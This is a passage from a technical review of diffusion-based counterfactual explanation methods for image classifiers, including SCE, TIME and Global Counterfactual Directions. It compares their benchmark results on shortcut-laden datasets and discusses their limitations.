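Faithfulness is hard to achieve because a classifier's output can be irregular even among realistic images. Suppose a classifier's label changes when its score drops below zero. As the background gets 100 levels brighter, the score falls steadily from 1 to −1, crossing zero at 50 levels, except for a narrow dip below zero at 3 levels. The closest counterfactual is then an image 3 levels brighter. It is realistic, but a person can hardly see the change, and it doesn't show how the score generally depends on brightness.

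SCE smooths out such dips before it searches:

1. Train a copy of the target classifier to match its outputs on altered and blended images, using smooth activation functions.
2. Add noise to the current image, denoise it, and carry the copy's gradient back through the denoiser to update the image, much as ACE does.
3. Replace the areas that should stay the same with the original after every update. ACE does this only once, at the end.
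4. Stop when the target classifier itself changes its answer.
5. Search again for another counterfactual, blocking the changes that the previous one made.

An irregularity that SCE smooths away in its copy of the target classifier is still present in the target classifier itself and may affect its decisions on real images. A user who wants to know why the classifier failed on one strange photograph might need the detail that SCE removes.

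### Tests on known shortcuts

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on six combinations of data and classifier. Two use ordinary CelebA portraits. Two use portraits with a small copyright tag that tends to accompany smiles, one with a ResNet-18 and one with a vision transformer. The fifth uses the Square data set, where background brightness is a shortcut. The sixth uses a subset of the Camelyon17 tissue images in which all malignant samples come from one hospital and all benign samples from another.

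As in Bender and Morik's tests, a flip counts as confirmed only if a second network, trained to imitate the target classifier, also predicts the new class. Bender and colleagues report confirmed flips only as a share of successful flips, which favours a method that flips just a few easy images. Each cell below gives the flip ratio, then the share of all images with a confirmed flip, calculated from their results.

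| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0%, 97.0% | 100%, 91.0% | 100%, 78.0% | 81.0%, 75.0% |
| Blond hair | 51.0%, 41.0% | 92.0%, 59.0% | 75.0%, 39.2% | 91.0%, 89.0% |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0%, 19.0% | 88.5%, 11.0% | 57.5%, 8.5% | 94.0%, 94.0% |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 59.0%, 32.2% | 90.0%, 14.0% | 75.0%, 8.0% | 66.5%, 42.5% |
| Square | 3.4%, 3.4% | 31.9%, 9.1% | 24.0%, 8.8% | 100%, 96.1% |
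| Tissue samples | 56.5%, 16.5% | 93.0%, 41.5% | 77.5%, 46.5% | 53.0%, 53.0% |

SCE ranks last on ordinary smiles, the task researchers most often use to compare these methods, and first on the other five tasks. DiME's results change the most between smile tasks with and without the tag. Adding the tag lowers DiME's flip ratio with the ResNet-18 only from 100 to 88.5 per cent, but its confirmed flips fall from 91 to 11 per cent.

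The test may favour SCE, because SCE takes its gradients from a network trained to imitate the target classifier, and the test uses another such network to judge the results. Changes that work on one imitation may transfer more easily to another imitation than to the original classifier.

The data sets with known shortcuts allow a more direct check. Bender and colleagues measured how often a counterfactual changed the dominant feature, relative to how often that feature dominated the classifier's decision. On Square, the score was 0 per cent for DiME, 7.4 for FastDiME, 36.7 for ACE and 103.9 for SCE. DiME's few successful counterfactuals missed the feature that mattered most. On the tagged portraits with the ResNet-18, FastDiME scored higher than SCE, at 86.6 against 81.7. A score above 100 means that the method changed the dominant feature more often than that feature dominated the decision,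 although Bender and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

Another test measured whether the counterfactuals helped to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers examines each counterfactual and proposes corrections to the training data, and the classifier is then retrained. The gain is the percentage by which this reduces the classifier's errors on data without the shortcut. If accuracy on that data rises from 60 to 80 per cent, errors fall from 40 to 20 per cent, so the gain is 50 per cent.

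| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Smile with tag, transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Square | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Tissue samples | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

This is better evidence than FID that an explanation is useful, because a realistic image doesn't help repair the classifier if it hides the shortcut. But the simulated user has access to the ground truth, and a person might not notice the same change or understand what it means.

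That difference also matters for the argument against realism, because a change that follows the classifier's gradient off the data manifold may look like noise to a person. Bender and colleagues' own ablation on Square supports keeping the denoiser:

| Version of SCE | Flip ratio | Share of flips confirmed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the denoiser | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
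| Without keeping the edit sparse | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Complete method | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

SCE needs the denoiser to avoid adversarial flips and the smoothed copy to find any counterfactuals. The results therefore support using realism to make changes visible, but not to rank explanations. However, they come from a very simple artificial data set, and results on photographs might differ.

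The denoiser can also hide how a classifier responds to combinations that are rare in the training images. For example, C-VCE failed to add beards to women.

Producing several counterfactuals can reveal more about a classifier than making one more realistic. SCE found two ways to lower a classifier's smile score. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other drew a dark outline around the face without changing the mouth. To measure such differences, Bender and colleagues compare the directions in which two counterfactuals change an image's attributes. SCE scored 72.9 on this measure, compared with 42.4 for DiME. Unlike LPIPS, the measure is largely unaffected by differences in the background.

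### TIME

TIME and GCD are meant for classifiers that people can query but not inspect, such as a commercial service that returns only its answers. TIME uses textual inversion to add the classifier's labels to Stable Diffusion as new words. This technique leaves the image generator unchanged and adjusts only the numbers representing each word until the word produces the desired kind of image.

Jeanneret and colleagues first use all the training images to learn a context word that captures what the data set generally looks like. They then learn a word for each class, using only the images that the target classifier assigns to that class. Learning these words takes hours, whereas training a new diffusion model takes days.

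To make a counterfactual, TIME inverts the factual image with the word for its current class and denoises it with the word for the target class. The guidance moves towards one prompt and away from the other:

ε̂ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, t, C_target) − w ε_θ(x_t, t, C_factual)

The two prompts are swapped during inversion. Subtracting the factual-class prompt instead of an empty one raised the flip ratio from 75.9 to 92.9 per cent in a test on 1,000 portraits.

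For the inversion, TIME uses EDICT, a method by Wallace and colleagues that avoids the error of DDIM inversion. EDICT keeps two copies of the noisy image, x and y, and updates each with the noise predicted from the other. One such update has the form

x′ = a x + b ε_θ(y)

Here a and b are known numbers from the noise schedule. Because this update doesn't change y, the inversion can compute ε_θ(y) exactly and recover x = (x′ − b ε_θ(y))/a.

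TIME flips smile labels on CelebA-HQ about as often as the gradient-based methods do. For age, it flips 89.9 per cent of labels and preserves the person's identity in 79.3 per cent of cases, compared with 97.0 and 95.0 per cent for DiME. In driving scenes, it flips 81.8 per cent of labels but changes most of the picture, with an FID of 51.5 against 7.94 for DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that scenes with many relevant objects need methods designed for them.

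TIME's larger weakness as an explanation is that it learns about the classifier only from the labels it assigns to the training images. Suppose that every pneumonia patient's X-ray has a hospital marker and no other X-ray does. One classifier uses only the lungs and another only the marker, but both assign the same labels to all the training images. TIME would learn the same words for both and guide its counterfactuals in the same way, even though the true explanations are different. The two classifiers' gradients would at least differ, but TIME doesn't use them. It runs the target classifier on the finished image only to decide whether to try again with other settings.

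TIME also needs the images the classifier was trained on, or similar ones. An outside researcher with access to a hospital's classifier but not to its X-rays would have trouble using TIME.

### Global Counterfactual Directions

GCD learns from a single image by querying the classifier about many variations of it. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short code z, typically 512 numbers describing its main content, and a noise image x_T that holds fine details. The search has four stages:

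1. Encode one source image and make many small random changes to z, leaving x_T fixed.
2. Decode each changed code into an image. Record the classifier's score f and the LPIPS distance s from the source image.
3. Train a small proxy network to predict both numbers from the code.
4. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predictions, f_p and s_p, at the source image's code.

The gradient is the g-direction:

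d = ∇_z [f_p(z) + λ s_p(z)]

Here a lower score f means the image is closer to the target class. The method moves an image's code in the direction −d, tries several distances and keeps the edit with the best combination of score and similarity. The proxy replaces the classifier's gradients, and no gradient has to pass through the denoiser.

The distance term should have little effect on the g-direction, because LPIPS is at its minimum at the source image and a good proxy would therefore have almost no distance gradient there. The term matters more for what Sobieski and Biecek call h-directions, the directions in which the proxy's loss curves most strongly. The h-directions are at right angles to one another in the code. This is meant to make them affect different features, but they can still change the same visible feature.

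Sobieski and Biecek's main finding is that one g-direction, found from one image, can flip the classifier's decisions across a whole data set. They report better results than TIME on CelebA-HQ, results competitive with gradient-based methods on both CelebA and CelebA-HQ, and successful use on chest X-rays. Bender and colleagues disagree about the comparison with gradient-based methods. They describe TIME, GCD and DiffEx as weaker on the usual metrics, but include none of the three in their experiments. According to *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), DiffEx gets attributes relevant to the subject from a vision-language model and edits them with an existing diffusion model.

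Unlike separate counterfactuals for each image, a shared direction can summarise a classifier's general behaviour, but it may miss the reason for one unusual decision. If a classifier usually relies on the mouth to recognise a smile but misclassifies one portrait because of a shadow, the shared direction will probably still change the mouth and flip the label.

GCD can also miss small features because it edits only z. Sobieski and Biecek note that changing x_T affects details such as earrings and strands of hair. If the autoencoder stores a hospital's text marker in x_T, every image given to the classifier during the search will have the same marker, so the proxy can't learn that the classifier depends on it.
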